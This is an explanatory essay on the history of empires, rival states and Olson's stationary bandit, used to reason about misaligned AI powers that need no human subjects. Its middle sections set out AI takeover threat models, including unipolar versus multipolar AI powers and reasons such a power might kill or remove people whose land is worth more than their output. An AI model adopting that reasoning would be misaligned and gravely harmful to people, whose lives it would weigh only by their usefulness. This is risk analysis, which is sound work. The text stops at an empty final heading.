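# What the history of empires and rival states can and cannot tell us about AI powers that need no human subjects

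## What the comparison between empires and rival states assumes about subjects

Historians and economists have long compared large regions governed by one ruler, as the Mediterranean was under the Roman emperors, with regions divided among several independent rulers, as Europe was among its kings and republics after Rome fell. Scholars have used the comparison to explain industrial growth and the origin of parliaments, among other things. Much of it concerns how ordinary people fared: how likely they were to die by violence, how much tax they paid, and what they could do about a bad ruler. Some writers on artificial intelligence now make a similar comparison. They ask whether, in a future where AI systems hold most of the power, people would be safer under one such system or several.

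An empire here means one ruler governing a whole region with no rival of comparable strength inside it. Rival states are several independent rulers of comparable strength who compete and may fight. The difference is a matter of degree, and a rough measure is the share of a region's people under one ruler. According to Walter Scheidel's *Escape from Rome* (2019), Rome ruled more than 80 percent of Europe's people, and no later power ruled more than about 20 percent.

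### Peace under one ruler

The best-known picture of a contented empire comes from the eighteenth-century English historian Edward Gibbon. The first chapter of his *Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire* describes a "happy period of more than fourscore years" under Nerva, Trajan, Hadrian and the two Antonines. In *General Observations on the Fall of the Roman Empire in the West*, Gibbon argued that the empire was firm because the conquered nations had given up even the wish for independence and thought of themselves as Roman. A footnote lists revolts and breakaway provinces, and Gibbon leaves readers to decide how much they weaken this argument.

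In *The Evolution of War*, Ian Morris (2012) argues that foragers who lost a fight could usually move away and start again, but farmers on crowded land could not, so the winners absorbed them into larger societies. The rulers of those societies then had a reason to stop their subjects from fighting one another, because a population at peace with itself fought better against outsiders. Greater wealth followed as a side effect.

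Morris estimates that 10 to 20 percent of people in Stone Age societies commonly died by violence. Under the Roman, Han Chinese and Mauryan Indian empires the share was perhaps 2 to 5 percent. It rose to perhaps 5 to 10 percent between 200 and 1400 CE, when empires across the same belt of Eurasia kept breaking up, and was 1 to 2 percent in the twentieth century. Morris admits that the two middle figures are guesses based on literature, art and scattered excavations, because no reliable statistics survive. Morris (2014) extended the argument to European colonial conquest in *War! What Is It Good For?* A passage quoted in a Times Higher Education review grants that conquest had "devastating consequences" in many places but holds that, on the whole, the conquerors began to make their subjects "safer and richer". This claim covers only people who became subjects, not those whom the conquerors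 killed or drove off the land.

Another claim is that an empire can tax more lightly than rival states can. Charles Tilly's *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985) sets out the economic argument, which goes back to Frederic Lane, a historian of Venice. Lane treated governments as businesses that sell protection, whether or not people want it. He thought competition generally raises costs in this business, unlike in most others, because the production of violence has large economies of scale. Tilly gives an example in imaginary units. A prince who collects 75 in taxes and spends 50 on holding off enemies and keeping subjects in line keeps 25 as tribute. Without the enemies, the prince could spend less than 50. An empire could therefore tax less, but it might not, since Lane expected a self-interested monarch to push tribute as high as it would go. The cost of rivalry to taxpayers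 is easier to document. British taxes rose from 15 to 24 percent of national income during the Napoleonic Wars.

### Restraint among several rulers

Gibbon also made the opposite case in the same essay. The Roman provinces had given up their freedom and military spirit for union, and the happiness of a hundred million people depended on the merit of one or two men, "perhaps children". Europe in Gibbon's day had twelve kingdoms, three substantial republics and many smaller states. With so many rulers, it was more likely that some would be capable, and "fear and shame" before one another restrained the worst abuses. Subjects could also leave. In a 1776 passage reprinted by Liberty Fund, Gibbon observed that the victim of a Roman emperor had nowhere to flee, and contrasted this with a Europe of many states.

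Montesquieu had drawn a similar contrast in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), between the great empires of Asia, which he thought were bound to be despotic, and the medium-sized states of Europe, where government by law could last. David Hume made an economic version of the argument in *Of the Jealousy of Trade*, arguing that emulation among rival nations keeps industry alive in all of them.

Scheidel has since used the idea to explain why north-western Europe pulled ahead of China. Many other explanations have been offered, including colonial trade, scientific culture and constant war, and he argues that every one of them depends on the fact that nothing like the Roman Empire ever returned to Europe. In Stanford News's (2019) summary, Europeans experimented and competed once they were free of an imperial monopoly. Rulers were also weaker at home. According to a Cato Institute review of his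 book, European kings had to bargain with independent aristocrats and often with some kind of parliament.

In Tilly's account, such bargaining began when rulers at war had to take men, food and money from the population. When ordinary people resisted hard enough, the authorities conceded guarantees of rights, representative institutions and courts of appeal, which then limited what later rulers could do. Tilly acknowledges that the essay has "few illustrations and no evidence worthy of the name", so support for the account has to come from the histories of particular countries.

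Morris and Tilly both think that war built the large states. Morris measures the fall in violent deaths once a state had pacified its territory, while Tilly traces the deals its rulers had to make to keep fighting outside it.

### From states to AI powers

An AI power is an AI system, or a group of them acting together, that holds territory, industry or force as a state does and is not under human direction. None exists yet. The worry is about misaligned AI powers. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* reserves the word "misaligned" for AIs that go egregiously against their developer's intentions and that no other group of humans controls. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, uses a wider definition, which covers AI systems acting in conflict with human goals or values in general. Neither definition requires the system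 to be conscious, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats the belief that only a conscious AI could be a threat as a common misconception. A misaligned system also doesn't have to dislike people, since it may just pursue something that no human wants.

In this comparison, several misaligned AI powers at war correspond to rival states, and a single such power, or a coalition that keeps the peace among its members, corresponds to an empire. The coalition fits less well because it has several rulers. People under it might have an empire's peace, but it is unclear whether they could also escape one ruler by fleeing to another, as Gibbon's fugitives could among rival states.

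The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein discuss nearly this choice in *The Polarity Problem*, calling the outcomes "unipolar" (one superintelligent AI shapes the future) and "multipolar" (several do). Much of the paper models which outcome is more likely. In the simplest model, a single power results whenever the first AI can prepare an attack in less time than the second needs to catch up and prepare a defence. They tentatively judge several powers safer, partly for a statistical reason. If each new AI has a ten percent chance of sharing human values, a single winner has only that chance of being on humanity's side, whereas about a tenth of a large population will be. This reason does not apply if every AI power is assumed to be misaligned.

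Their other reason, drawn from the history of states, still holds under that assumption. Small states often have influence as members of coalitions, so humanity might too. They weigh this against the danger that AI powers would fight long, wasteful wars and humanity would end up as a "civilian casualty". They concede that a single power could be safer if such wars were likely enough. The analogy with small states needs some care, because a small state usually brings something to its coalition, such as a harbour, a vote or some troops, and it is not obvious what people would bring to a coalition of AI powers.

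Peace between AI powers would not necessarily protect people. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines conflict broadly, as any outcome among parties whose aims partly clash that is off the Pareto frontier, meaning that some alternative would leave at least one party better off and none worse off. AI powers that had exhausted all such gains among themselves would count as free of conflict, and if people are not a party, the definition leaves out their losses. Two AI powers could reach an efficient settlement over a piece of land without regard to who was living there.

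### What both claims take for granted

The rulers in both historical claims want their subjects alive, working and obedient. To need subjects is to rely on people for income, labour, soldiers, officials or willing obedience.

In the case for empire, conquerors keep order because they need their subjects. According to a review of Morris's book in the Australian Book Review, rulers have to ask what they can afford for armies and how to keep their people healthy enough to support those armies. They therefore need settled, productive societies, whose members benefit "incidentally".

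In the case for rivalry, rulers give way because they need their subjects. Tilly points out that no monarch of anything larger than a small city-state could govern by armed force alone, or pay for a staff large enough to reach every ordinary citizen. European kings worked through local magnates, who might side with rebels, and borrowed from financiers, who could withdraw their credit. Kings guaranteed rights in exchange for support they could not get on easier terms.

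In Gibbon's older argument, however, rulers restrained themselves partly out of shame, which a king can feel before other kings whether or not he needs his peasants. This is one reason to consider the effects of empire and rivalry separately rather than assume that they persist or disappear together.

Needing subjects also led rulers to harm them greatly. They conscripted people, forced them to work and taxed them to pay for wars they had not chosen. Tilly compares governments to racketeers, who create a danger and then charge for protection from it, and who depend on the people they charge. Removing the need would also remove some of this harm, so it is not clear at the outset whether people would be better or worse off.

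### Supposing that the ruler gets nothing

We can test how much of the history depends on rulers needing their subjects by taking each link between empire or rivalry and the lives of ordinary people, supposing that the ruler gets nothing from those people, and seeing whether the effect remains. In this scenario, machines earn the revenue, fight the wars and staff the offices, and nobody's consent makes governing any easier. This is an extreme supposition, and how close AI systems could come to it is a separate question. A ruler who doesn't need people might still be fond of them, fear them or want their land.

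Income is the most direct link between a ruler's interests and the welfare of subjects. A ruler who taxes the same people year after year gains when they prosper, which is the core of the economist Mancur Olson's theory of the "stationary bandit". An AI power that needs no human subjects would not depend on their prosperity for revenue. The question is then whether it would have any other reason to keep order among them or see that they are fed.

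In Tilly's account, rulers must take the means of war, including money and soldiers, from the population, and the population can make this difficult. Rival AI powers might fight as often as rival kings did, but if each builds and operates its own weapons, it is unclear whether war would still make them need anything from the population. Newer states whose armies were equipped from abroad, which Tilly discusses at the end of the essay, are a partial precedent.

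Exit and obedience are harder to judge. When someone leaves a country, the old ruler loses a taxpayer and the person who leaves gains a refuge. The first effect clearly involves the ruler's need for subjects. The second may not, since Gibbon's fugitive is safer abroad even if the emperor never misses him. But he needs a second ruler willing to let him in, and if rulers need no human subjects, he has nothing that this ruler wants. As for obedience, Tilly borrows from the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe the view that a ruler's authority depends less on the assent of the governed than on whether other power-holders back up the ruler's decisions. If Stinchcombe is right, the consent of ordinary subjects mattered less to past rulers than the usual story implies, and there is less of this effect to lose, though among AI powers the other power-holders might all be machines.

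Rulers have sometimes profited by killing or expelling a population whose land they wanted or whose resistance they feared. The value of the population's labour was a reason not to. An AI power that needs no human subjects would lack that reason, so its treatment of people would depend on how much it gained from removing them and whether anything else restrained it. Redwood Research names two possible gains for a misaligned AI: mass killing might make a takeover more likely to succeed, or might help the AI keep power afterwards.

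Whether a power needs human subjects seems to matter least for collateral harm, which nobody intends. Examples include Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's "civilian casualty" and the deaths Redwood Research expects from unrestrained industrial growth, if AIs were to boil the oceans or break up the biosphere for materials without regard for the people who depend on them. But it still makes some difference. Tilly describes royal troops who had to provide for themselves and so preyed on civilians. Machines do not eat, so an army of them would have no reason to take a village's food, though it might still destroy the village on its way somewhere else.

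## Why a ruler who lives off subjects protects them

A ruler with no goodwill towards subjects may still protect them for the taxes they pay. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) builds a theory of government on this idea, starting with bandits.

Roving bandits take everything they can carry, because whatever one leaves behind the next will take. Villagers who expect to lose the harvest have little reason to plant much, and soon there is little to steal. A bandit strong enough to hold the area can do better by settling there. He drives off other thieves and takes only part of what people produce each year, so they have a reason to produce more, knowing they will keep the rest. He forbids murder and maiming because dead or injured subjects would pay him less tax. He also pays for roads, courts or anything else that raises taxable income by enough to cover his costs. Olson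 called this ruler a stationary bandit. He got the idea while reading about a Chinese warlord of the 1920s, whose subjects apparently preferred his heavy taxes to the raids of passing bandits.

Olson compared such a ruler to a rancher, who makes sure that his cattle have water and protection, and objected to comparing him to a wolf that preys on elk. He still expected the ruler to raise taxes until any further increase would shrink the economy so much that he collected less. He thought that the Bourbon kings of France, the Habsburg kings of Spain and the later Roman emperors all went at least that far.

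A rancher has no use for animals that cost more than they bring in. Olson notes that hunter-gatherers similarly had little or no reason to keep slaves, because a captive could not produce enough beyond his own food to make guarding him worthwhile. He cites a survey of ethnographic accounts that found slaves almost absent from the simplest societies and common in more advanced agricultural ones. Low output protected hunter-gatherers from slavery, but it also gave a victor no economic reason to keep a captive alive.

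### Rulers who expect to leave

The stationary bandit's restraint depends on how long he expects to stay. Suppose an ox is worth 10 and brings in 1 a year in tax. A ruler who expects to last twenty years gains more by leaving it with the farmer, while one who expects to last five gains more by taking it. According to Olson, a ruler with no reason to care about future output has the incentives of a roving bandit and becomes one. This is why subjects could sincerely wish the king a long life and might want his son to succeed him, even if the son had no talent for ruling. A promise not to confiscate anything would not protect them, because no court in an autocracy can hold the ruler to it.

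The FDLR, a militia in the eastern Congo, provides unusually direct evidence. It descends from forces that carried out the Rwandan genocide of 1994, and it had weak ties to the Congolese villagers it ruled, so affection is unlikely to explain any restraint. *On the Ends of the State* (Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2021) uses records from 239 villages, eighteen of them in a district that the militia controlled. Before 2009 the militia taxed those eighteen, judged disputes in nearly all of them and rarely pillaged them. A village brought in about $500 a year in poll tax and only $83 in pillaged goods. Then 30,000 Congolese and United Nations soldiers drove the militia into a nearby forest, from which it could still raid the villages but no longer tax them. Its pillaging of the same villages rose by 350 percent, with no change elsewhere. A former fighter from the region told the researchers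 that "the bandit is only your friend if he gets something out of it." They also checked whether revenge or fighting with the army explained the rise and found that neither did.

Even before the plunder, only 22 percent of the militia's villages thought their security effective, compared with 38 percent of other villages, although the militia's villages were also more remote. *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, a journal article by the same team, reports that the plunder did not follow where the state negotiated with rebels instead of attacking them.

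Armed groups in the region also settled where there was something to tax. *On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra, 2020) compares what happened when demand rose for two minerals. Coltan is bulky and hard to hide, so armed groups settled at the mines, protected them and collected customs. Gold is easy to hide, so they settled in the villages where miners spent their earnings, and taxed people there. Having a stationary bandit from a militia or the army raised villagers' welfare.

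### How much order a ruler will pay for

Olson calls a ruler's stake in the output of a whole society an encompassing interest. If the ruler collects a third of any increase in national income, he will pay for order and other public goods until the last dollar he spends raises national income by three dollars, at which point his third just covers the cost. *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy* (Azfar and McGuire, 2001) gives the general rule that, with a tax rate of t, the last dollar of spending must raise output by 1/t dollars.

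*The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (McGuire and Olson 1998, first published in 1996) also applied the idea to democracies. A ruling majority earns wages and profits as well as controlling taxes, so it loses more than an autocrat when heavy taxation shrinks the economy. McGuire and Olson proved that it therefore takes less for itself. A majority that earns a large enough share of the national income takes nothing for itself and provides the ideal level of public goods.

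The following illustration uses invented numbers. Let A stand for how productive people are, G for the ruler's spending on order, and t for the tax rate. Output is

A√G(1 − t)

The square root means that each extra unit of order helps less than the one before, and the last factor means that people produce less as taxes rise. The ruler wants to maximise tax revenue minus spending on order:

A√G × t(1 − t) − G

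For any A and G, t(1 − t) is largest when t is 1/2. Substituting t = 1/2 gives A√G/4 − G, which is largest when √G equals A/8. Here are the results for three levels of productivity.

| Productivity (A) | Spending on order (G) | Output | Ruler's surplus | Subjects keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | 400 | 100 | 200 |
| 8 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When productivity falls to a tenth, subjects keep only a hundredth as much, because the ruler also cuts spending on order. When it falls to zero, the ruler spends nothing on order. Output here means only what the ruler wants and can tax, so people whose productivity is zero by this measure might still grow their own food, but they would have to defend it themselves.

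Even the productive subjects in the first row do much worse than they could. A government that taxed only to pay for order, and cared only about what people had left, would set the tax rate at 1/4 and spend 225, leaving people with 675. Olson claims only that the selfish ruler is much better for subjects than roving bandits.

### Income from elsewhere

If this ruler also receives 10,000 a year from a mine or a fleet of machines, his total surplus rises by 10,000 whatever he does about taxes and order, so his best choices don't change. With A at 80, he still taxes at 1/2 and spends 100 on order, although his subjects now provide less than 2 percent of his revenue. A ruler with no outside income and an A of 8 gets all his revenue from his subjects but spends only 1 on order. A ruler's spending on order therefore depends on how much more he collects from his subjects when he spends a little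 more on it, and the share of his revenue they provide is a poor guide to that spending.

*The Intelligence Curse* argues that advanced AI will remove powerful actors' incentive to invest in ordinary people, much as resource wealth leads states to neglect their citizens. In the model above, machine income alone would not remove that incentive. The machines would also have to reduce A by making people's work worth less, which they might well do if they can do the same work.

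Machines could also draw the ruler's money away from protecting people. The ruler in the example can afford everything worth buying. But if money is short and a unit spent on machines brings in 10, spending another unit on order is worthwhile only if it brings in at least 10 too. The ruler then spends 1 on order instead of 100, and subjects keep 20 instead of 200, although they are as productive as before.

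### Why rulers with other income may neglect people anyway

Rulers with large incomes from oil or minerals have often neglected their subjects, which suggests that the simple model is incomplete. One thing it omits is the trouble of taxing people, which requires officials and records and causes resentment. A poor ruler may accept this for a surplus of 100, while a ruler who already has 10,000 may not bother. If he stops taxing, he also loses his reason to pay for order, because he no longer gains from higher output. But this explanation works only if a ruler can be satisfied with the money he has. Olson thought that rulers' appetites for military power, prestige and territory went far beyond personal luxury, and an AI power with an open-ended goal might likewise keep collecting every surplus it could.

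Fear of losing power is another possible reason. McGuire (2015), in *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance*, assumes that the ruler keeps power indefinitely without spending anything to keep it. In Robinson's *When is a State Predatory?* (2001), a ruling group can lose power to the people it excludes. Roads and other public investments raise output, but they also help the excluded group to organise. The rulers build a road only if their share of the extra output covers both the cost of the road and the loss they expect from a greater risk of being ousted.

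In Robinson's model, natural resources make power more valuable without changing how much a road adds to output, so rulers have more to lose and build less. This effect disappears if holding power brings so little that nobody would seize it. Patience can also make rulers build less, the opposite of what Olson expected, because a ruling group that cares about the distant future places more value on keeping power. When Robinson allows roads to last, patience also gives rulers a reason to build, because they care more about the road's later benefits, and either effect can be stronger.

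Robinson supports the model with cases of rulers who seem to have feared development. The Congo had 90,000 miles of road at independence and about 6,000 left under Mobutu's rule. Trujillo avoided building roads to villages in the Dominican Republic. Robinson also cites the economic historian Paul Gregory's view that before the 1850s the Russian state feared that education would create opposition to the monarchy and that railways would help revolutionary workers move about. In 1850, Russia had 501 kilometres of track and Britain had 9,797.

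Some of Robinson's cases count against Olson more directly. Trujillo ruled for three decades and came to control about 85 percent of the Dominican economy, which should have given him an encompassing interest, yet public investment remained poor. The Somoza family owned about a third of Nicaragua's economy, and income per head grew by 0.8 percent a year under their rule, the slowest rate in Latin America. These are a few chosen cases, and Robinson concedes that a ruler who lasted for decades may have expected to fall at any moment, but argues that the Somozas felt secure for many years. A simpler objection is that a ruler who wants personal power more than revenue may ruin his own taxpayers. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) raises this possibility about Stalin and Mao.

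A ruler's need for people's income therefore protects them less than the worked example implies, since rulers who needed it sometimes kept their subjects poor on purpose. An AI power that people had no chance of overthrowing would lack the reason Robinson gives for doing this. People who were useless to an AI power but could still threaten it would be in a worse position, since it would have a reason to hold them down and would lose no income by doing so.

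### When people cost more than they yield

So far we have counted only one cost of having subjects, which is whatever the ruler chooses to spend on order. But people also occupy land and use water, food and fuel, which the ruler may want for something else. A purely self-interested ruler who did not fear what others might do would prefer people gone if the gain from taking over what they use exceeded the surplus they provide plus the cost of removing them.

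Suppose removing his subjects would free land and supplies worth 5 a year to the ruler. At a productivity of 80, they provide a surplus of 100, so he keeps them. At 8, they provide 1, so he gains by removing them if that costs less than 4 a year. If removal is free, he gains by it at any productivity below about 18. If they produce nothing, he gains whenever the land is worth more than the cost of clearing it. If they produce nothing and nobody else wants the land, he has no reason to remove them or to help them.

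A fixed outside income doesn't affect this comparison, but the source of that income might. For example, a ruler who owns machines may get more from a field by covering it with solar panels than by taxing the farmers who live on it.

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, is more optimistic. He applies Olson's reasoning to a misaligned AI that wants zinc, which people own, and that is too strong for them to resist or escape. Seizing everything brings it S in the first year and only s in each later year, because people stop producing much. Taxing them brings in T every year. If δ is the present value of one unit received next year, the AI prefers to tax when

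δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

For example, if S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, δ has to be at least two thirds. Thompson expects an AI to meet such a condition easily, because it has no natural lifespan and most of its existence lies in the future.

An AI gains nothing from taxing people who produce nothing it wants, however patient it is. Thompson's answer is that people would still have a comparative advantage in some work. Even if the AI were better than people at making zinc, it might have more valuable uses for its computing power, such as interstellar engineering, and so leave zinc to them. This is a good reason to think A would not fall all the way to zero, but it ignores the land and energy needed to support people. If the AI could use those resources to build and run a machine that made more zinc than the people did, it would gain by replacing them, and patience would only make the switch more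 attractive.

Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people. It would have little reason to steal from them, but it might harm them through pollution. He suggests that people could bribe it to stop, but it would be hard to bribe an AI that wants nothing they have.

### One secure owner and the absence of war

Olson's argument supports part of the case for empire, but it doesn't require an empire. The king of a small state with secure borders has the same reason to protect taxpayers as an emperor. That reason weakens when several rulers tax the same people, or when none of them knows how long he will hold a territory. Azfar and McGuire remark that competing warlords do worse than a single autocrat would, both for themselves and for their subjects. In the worked example with an A of 80, two rulers taxing the same people each set a rate of 1/3, ignoring the damage to the other's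 revenue. Together they spend about 20 on order instead of 100, and subjects keep about 40 instead of 200. War makes rulers less sure of keeping their territory. Olson notes that a ruler who expects to survive may still plunder a province if he thinks he could lose it.

People benefit from having one secure owner only if they are worth owning. If they yield nothing, a ruler spends nothing on them, whether secure or insecure. Insecurity also does them less harm. The FDLR militia came back to its villages for food, cattle and people to carry the loot, and a power that wanted none of these would have no reason to raid them.

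The absence of war doesn't depend on people's output, and it makes someone who lives between two armies safer even if neither side wants to tax him. But Morris also credits the large empires with stopping their subjects from killing one another. In the worked example, that protection is part of G, which a ruler pays for only while people are productive. An AI empire with no use for human output could therefore be free of war and still do nothing to stop people from robbing and killing one another.

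## When war between states won taxpayers and soldiers a voice

Olson's stationary bandit protects his subjects but gives them no say in how he rules. Part of the case for rival states is that war could force him to give them a say. In Tilly's account, a ruler threatened by a neighbour needed money and men quickly, so he granted rights to the people who supplied them. Those rights might outlast the war. Economists have since tested parts of this account on several centuries of wars.

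### What German towns gained

The German city of Dortmund ran up heavy debts during a twenty-month siege in 1388 and 1389. To repay them, it levied taxes on wealth in 1393, 1395 and 1396, and the citizens revolted. The city appeased them in 1400 by giving them six representatives on its council. Taxes stayed higher than before the siege, and some of the money paid for a new church tower.

Becker, Ferrara and colleagues (2025), in *Wars, Taxation, and Representation*, looked for the same pattern in 2,340 German towns between 1290 and 1710. They used an encyclopedia of German towns to find out, decade by decade, which wars each town had been through, who chose its council and what taxes it levied. But comparing towns that saw war with towns that didn't would be misleading, because autocratic rulers may start more wars, and their towns would then have weak councils for reasons unrelated to the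 fighting. The researchers therefore needed wars that broke out for reasons that had nothing to do with town government.

Many German wars were disputes over inheritance in noble families, and these were more likely when a ruler's first child was a girl. Duke George of Bavaria-Landshut, who had no son, named his daughter Elisabeth as his successor in 1496. This broke a family treaty under which his lands should have gone to Duke Albert of Bavaria-Munich, and a destructive two-year war began in 1503.

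Becker and colleagues divided the map into one-degree squares and identified the noble in each with the most family ties to other nobles. If that noble's first child was a girl, war in the square was about 23 percentage points more likely over the next decade than if the child was a boy. The average chance of war was 36 percent. Nobody could choose the child's sex, so chance decided which towns faced the extra risk. Where a daughter was born and no war followed, councils did not change, which suggests that daughters affected councils only by making war more likely.

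One more conflict made it 2 to 3 percentage points more likely that citizens elected their council without interference from the local lord, a large increase given that on average only 2.2 percent of towns had such a council. A conflict also added about two councillors, compared with an average of about five (counting towns without a council as zero). It made guilds, mostly associations of craftsmen, 13 percentage points more likely to have seats. The guild estimate is the least certain because it uses only 792 observations and meets only a lenient standard of statistical significance. Towns went through about three wars a century, and the gains in elections and council size were still visible two decades after a war.

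By then, towns had also adopted more of the taxes that require a register of people and property, such as taxes on income and inheritance. Becker and colleagues take this as a sign that rulers traded representation for revenue. But they have no direct evidence on how much rulers borrowed for their wars, so we can be more confident that war widened representation than that it did so through a bargain over money.

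The bargain also left most people out. Merchants, military specialists and lawyers dominated town government, especially in its early days. Villagers outside the walls, who made up most of the population, could not vote for a town council.

### Kings who stopped asking

A ruler at war has no need to bargain if he can take what he wants. The Ottoman sultans fought many expensive wars against European states, but they had no parliament that could refuse them taxes, and the wars did not produce one. After conquering Cyprus, the sultan conscripted a tenth of the population of several provinces to settle the island.

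Cox, Dincecco and Onorato (2025) use this contrast in *Warfare, Fiscal Gridlock, and State Formation during Europe’s Military Revolution* to argue that European institutions were already unusual before the great wars of the sixteenth century. Medieval European kings had hardly any officials outside their own estates, so nobles and towns collected taxes for them. The same nobles and towns sat in parliament, so if they refused a tax, the king would have had to rely on them to collect it anyway.

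After 1500, armies grew and weapons became more expensive, so a king could lose a war if his subjects refused to pay for it. Cox and colleagues followed 101 territories in nine western European monarchies. At the start, parliament could veto taxes in all of them, while the king decided how to spend the money. By 1789, kings had taken control of both taxes and spending in more than half of the territories, and parliaments had done so in 10 percent. The rest, mostly on the edges of their monarchies, still divided the two powers.

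War seems to have encouraged kings to try to reduce a territory's control over its taxes. A king who had fought throughout the previous decade was 3.6 percentage points more likely to make a serious attempt in any given year than a king who had not fought at all. If the chance in peacetime were zero, this would mean a 31 percent chance of at least one attempt over ten years.

Kings won more often than parliaments because a king could act alone and take on one territory at a time, while nobles and towns had to organise a common defence. Parliaments gained control of spending only by using substantial force, as in the Dutch Revolt and England's Glorious Revolution. In all but one of the absolutist monarchies, however, kings still had to let regional parliaments or towns control part of the spending in exchange for war funds.

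This is compatible with what Becker and colleagues found. War gave rulers a reason to bargain for consent when they could not collect money without it, but also a reason to find ways around it. German towns eventually suffered as rulers found those ways. Their self-government declined from the later seventeenth century, as rulers such as Frederick William of Brandenburg built absolute monarchies with professional armies. From about 1600, territories with well-developed taxes were also especially likely to capture towns from territories without them. The taxes that townspeople had accepted in return for a voice may therefore have helped build the states that later overruled them.

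### Wars that taxpayers did not pay for

Some rulers avoided the bargain by finding money elsewhere. According to Centeno's *Blood and Debt* (1997), Spain's Habsburg kings could fight without tightening their control over provincial finances because they had Latin American silver and bankers willing to risk huge sums. England had less outside money, and Centeno thinks this drove the early growth of its state.

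Centeno's main subject is Latin America in the nineteenth century. Wars there caused deficits, as they had in Europe, but governments, with one prominent exception, did not raise domestic taxes in response. In Peru, for example, income from guano, seabird droppings sold abroad as fertiliser, allowed the government to borrow heavily while neglecting its tax system. It also allowed Peru to abolish a regressive tax, the *contribución*, in 1855. This left the people who had paid the tax better off in at least one respect, but it also gave them one less thing to withhold from the government.

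Chile gained its outside income by conquering territory rich in nitrates. By 1900, nitrates and iodine provided half of the government's revenue, so the state could expand without confronting the country's extreme inequality. This war against rival states made the government less dependent on its own taxpayers, the reverse of what happened in Dortmund.

Centeno explains why states remained weak, not why their people lacked rights. *Blood and Debt* also emphasizes the order of events. War built institutions only where a political authority already existed and had ties to groups in society. The new Latin American republics often lacked both, so guano and nitrates are only part of the explanation.

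Foreign loans let many other governments avoid taxing their people. Queralt (2019), in *War, International Finance, and Fiscal Capacity in the Long Run*, studied how states around the world paid for wars from 1816 onwards. Wars paid for with taxes improved a state's ability to tax in the long run and made it easier for rulers and taxpayers to share power. Foreign loans brought no such lasting improvement if the borrower stopped paying and the lenders then cancelled the debt or accepted something other than tax revenue.

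Queralt explains in *Pawned States* (2022) that many rulers preferred foreign loans to higher taxes because raising taxes required them to pay officials and might force them to give taxpayers a say in spending. A loan let them postpone both. After the Napoleonic Wars, investors in London lent to dozens of unstable countries with no record of repayment, at interest rates much like those European states had paid before 1800. The borrowers offered state monopolies, railways or customs houses as security. In a study of more than 700 loans issued between 1858 and 1914, Queralt found that such pledges lowered the interest rate for poorer countries. When a government defaulted, its lenders could take over a pledged customs house and collect the duties themselves.

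Loans from a ruler's own subjects worked differently. In *Foreign Loans and State Weakening*, an article about the book, Queralt points out that domestic lenders could easily agree to refuse further credit, or even back a rival for the throne. A ruler who feared this had good reason to build a tax system that could repay the loans. Japan borrowed abroad without falling into a debt trap, which Queralt attributes to its unusually strong domestic credit market.

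Queralt also finds that the countries that relied most on foreign money to fight wars before 1914 are worse at collecting taxes today. Cause and effect are hard to separate, because unstable governments that were bad at collecting taxes were also more likely to borrow abroad. Queralt uses statistical methods intended to deal with this problem. The evidence is stronger for taxation than for political rights, since only some of the countries that paid for wars from their own resources ended up with stronger democratic institutions.

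Schenoni (2019) questions the established consensus that war did not build states in Latin America. Data on the region up to 1913 also complicate the story about loans, because conflicts between states did not increase borrowing or customs revenue and may have reduced them. Currencies, however, lost value. A government that prints money to pay its bills takes value from everyone who holds the currency, without asking them first. People could still resist afterwards, and coups and civil wars were about twice as likely in the context of international war. So even a government that needed its people's money could get it without offering them a voice.

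### What soldiers gained

Rulers also needed people to fight. Medieval knights served in exchange for land and legal privileges, and some of Europe's first parliaments grew out of assemblies where knights defended those privileges. Towns supplied militias and received rights of self-government. Cologne's citizens won independence from their archbishop in return for serving in a war over the duchy of Limburg, which ended in 1288.

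The number of men a ruler could use depended partly on technology. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014) studied the armies of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. They argue that railways made very large armies possible in the nineteenth century by moving and supplying them, and that precise long-range weapons made such armies less useful in the late twentieth. They found little evidence that the French Revolution, often credited with creating the mass army, was a turning point in the share of the population that states mobilised.

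A state that conscripts millions of men has to worry about whether they will fight well. Becker and colleagues cite an argument by the economists Ticchi and Vindigni that democracy helped motivate conscripts. A government could promise them a larger share of the national income after the war, but an autocrat could break the promise once the war was won. Conscripts who had the vote could hold the government to it.

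*The Conscription of Wealth* (Scheve and Stasavage 2010) connects mass armies with taxes on the rich. During the First World War, campaigners argued that a state that conscripted the labour and lives of ordinary men should also conscript the wealth of the rich, many of whom were profiting from the war. Countries that mobilised mass armies raised their top rates of income tax much more than countries that stayed out. In the United States, the top rate rose from 7 percent in 1915 to 77 percent in 1918. Governments at war also needed revenue, and Goenaga and colleagues note that the total wars of the twentieth century increased it greatly. But the need for revenue alone would not explain why governments took so much of it from the rich.

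Soldiers gained a political voice too. In 1918, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, and to men as young as 19 if they had served in the war. During the Vietnam War, Americans who wanted to lower the voting age from 21 argued that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote, and in 1971 a constitutional amendment lowered the voting age to 18.

### After the need had passed

The United States stopped drafting soldiers two years after that amendment, and the voting age is still 18. Britain's last conscripts left the army in 1963, and nobody lost the vote as a result. High taxes on the rich did not last as well. The top American rate was 94 percent near the end of the Second World War and 28 percent in 1988, although most of the fall came long after the war and also had other causes.

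These examples show that a right can survive the need that helped create it, but not that it could survive if the state needed nothing from people at all. After Britain and the United States stopped conscripting their citizens, they still taxed them and relied on them to staff the government and the armed forces. Leaders who wanted to take the vote away would also have had to win elections among the people who had it. Scottish Highland chiefs had given their tenants no such lasting power, and many tenants lost their land after the chiefs stopped needing fighting men.

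Rights lasted best where they gave people some means of defending them. Cox and colleagues found this pattern among parliaments too. Once a parliament controlled spending, it could better resist the king's next attempt to weaken it. A parliament that could only refuse new taxes was easier to defeat, because the king still had money and patronage to use against it. The only parliament they know of that lost control of spending before 1800 is England's Rump Parliament, which held it briefly before losing it to Cromwell's dictatorship in 1653.

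### An AI power with its own army

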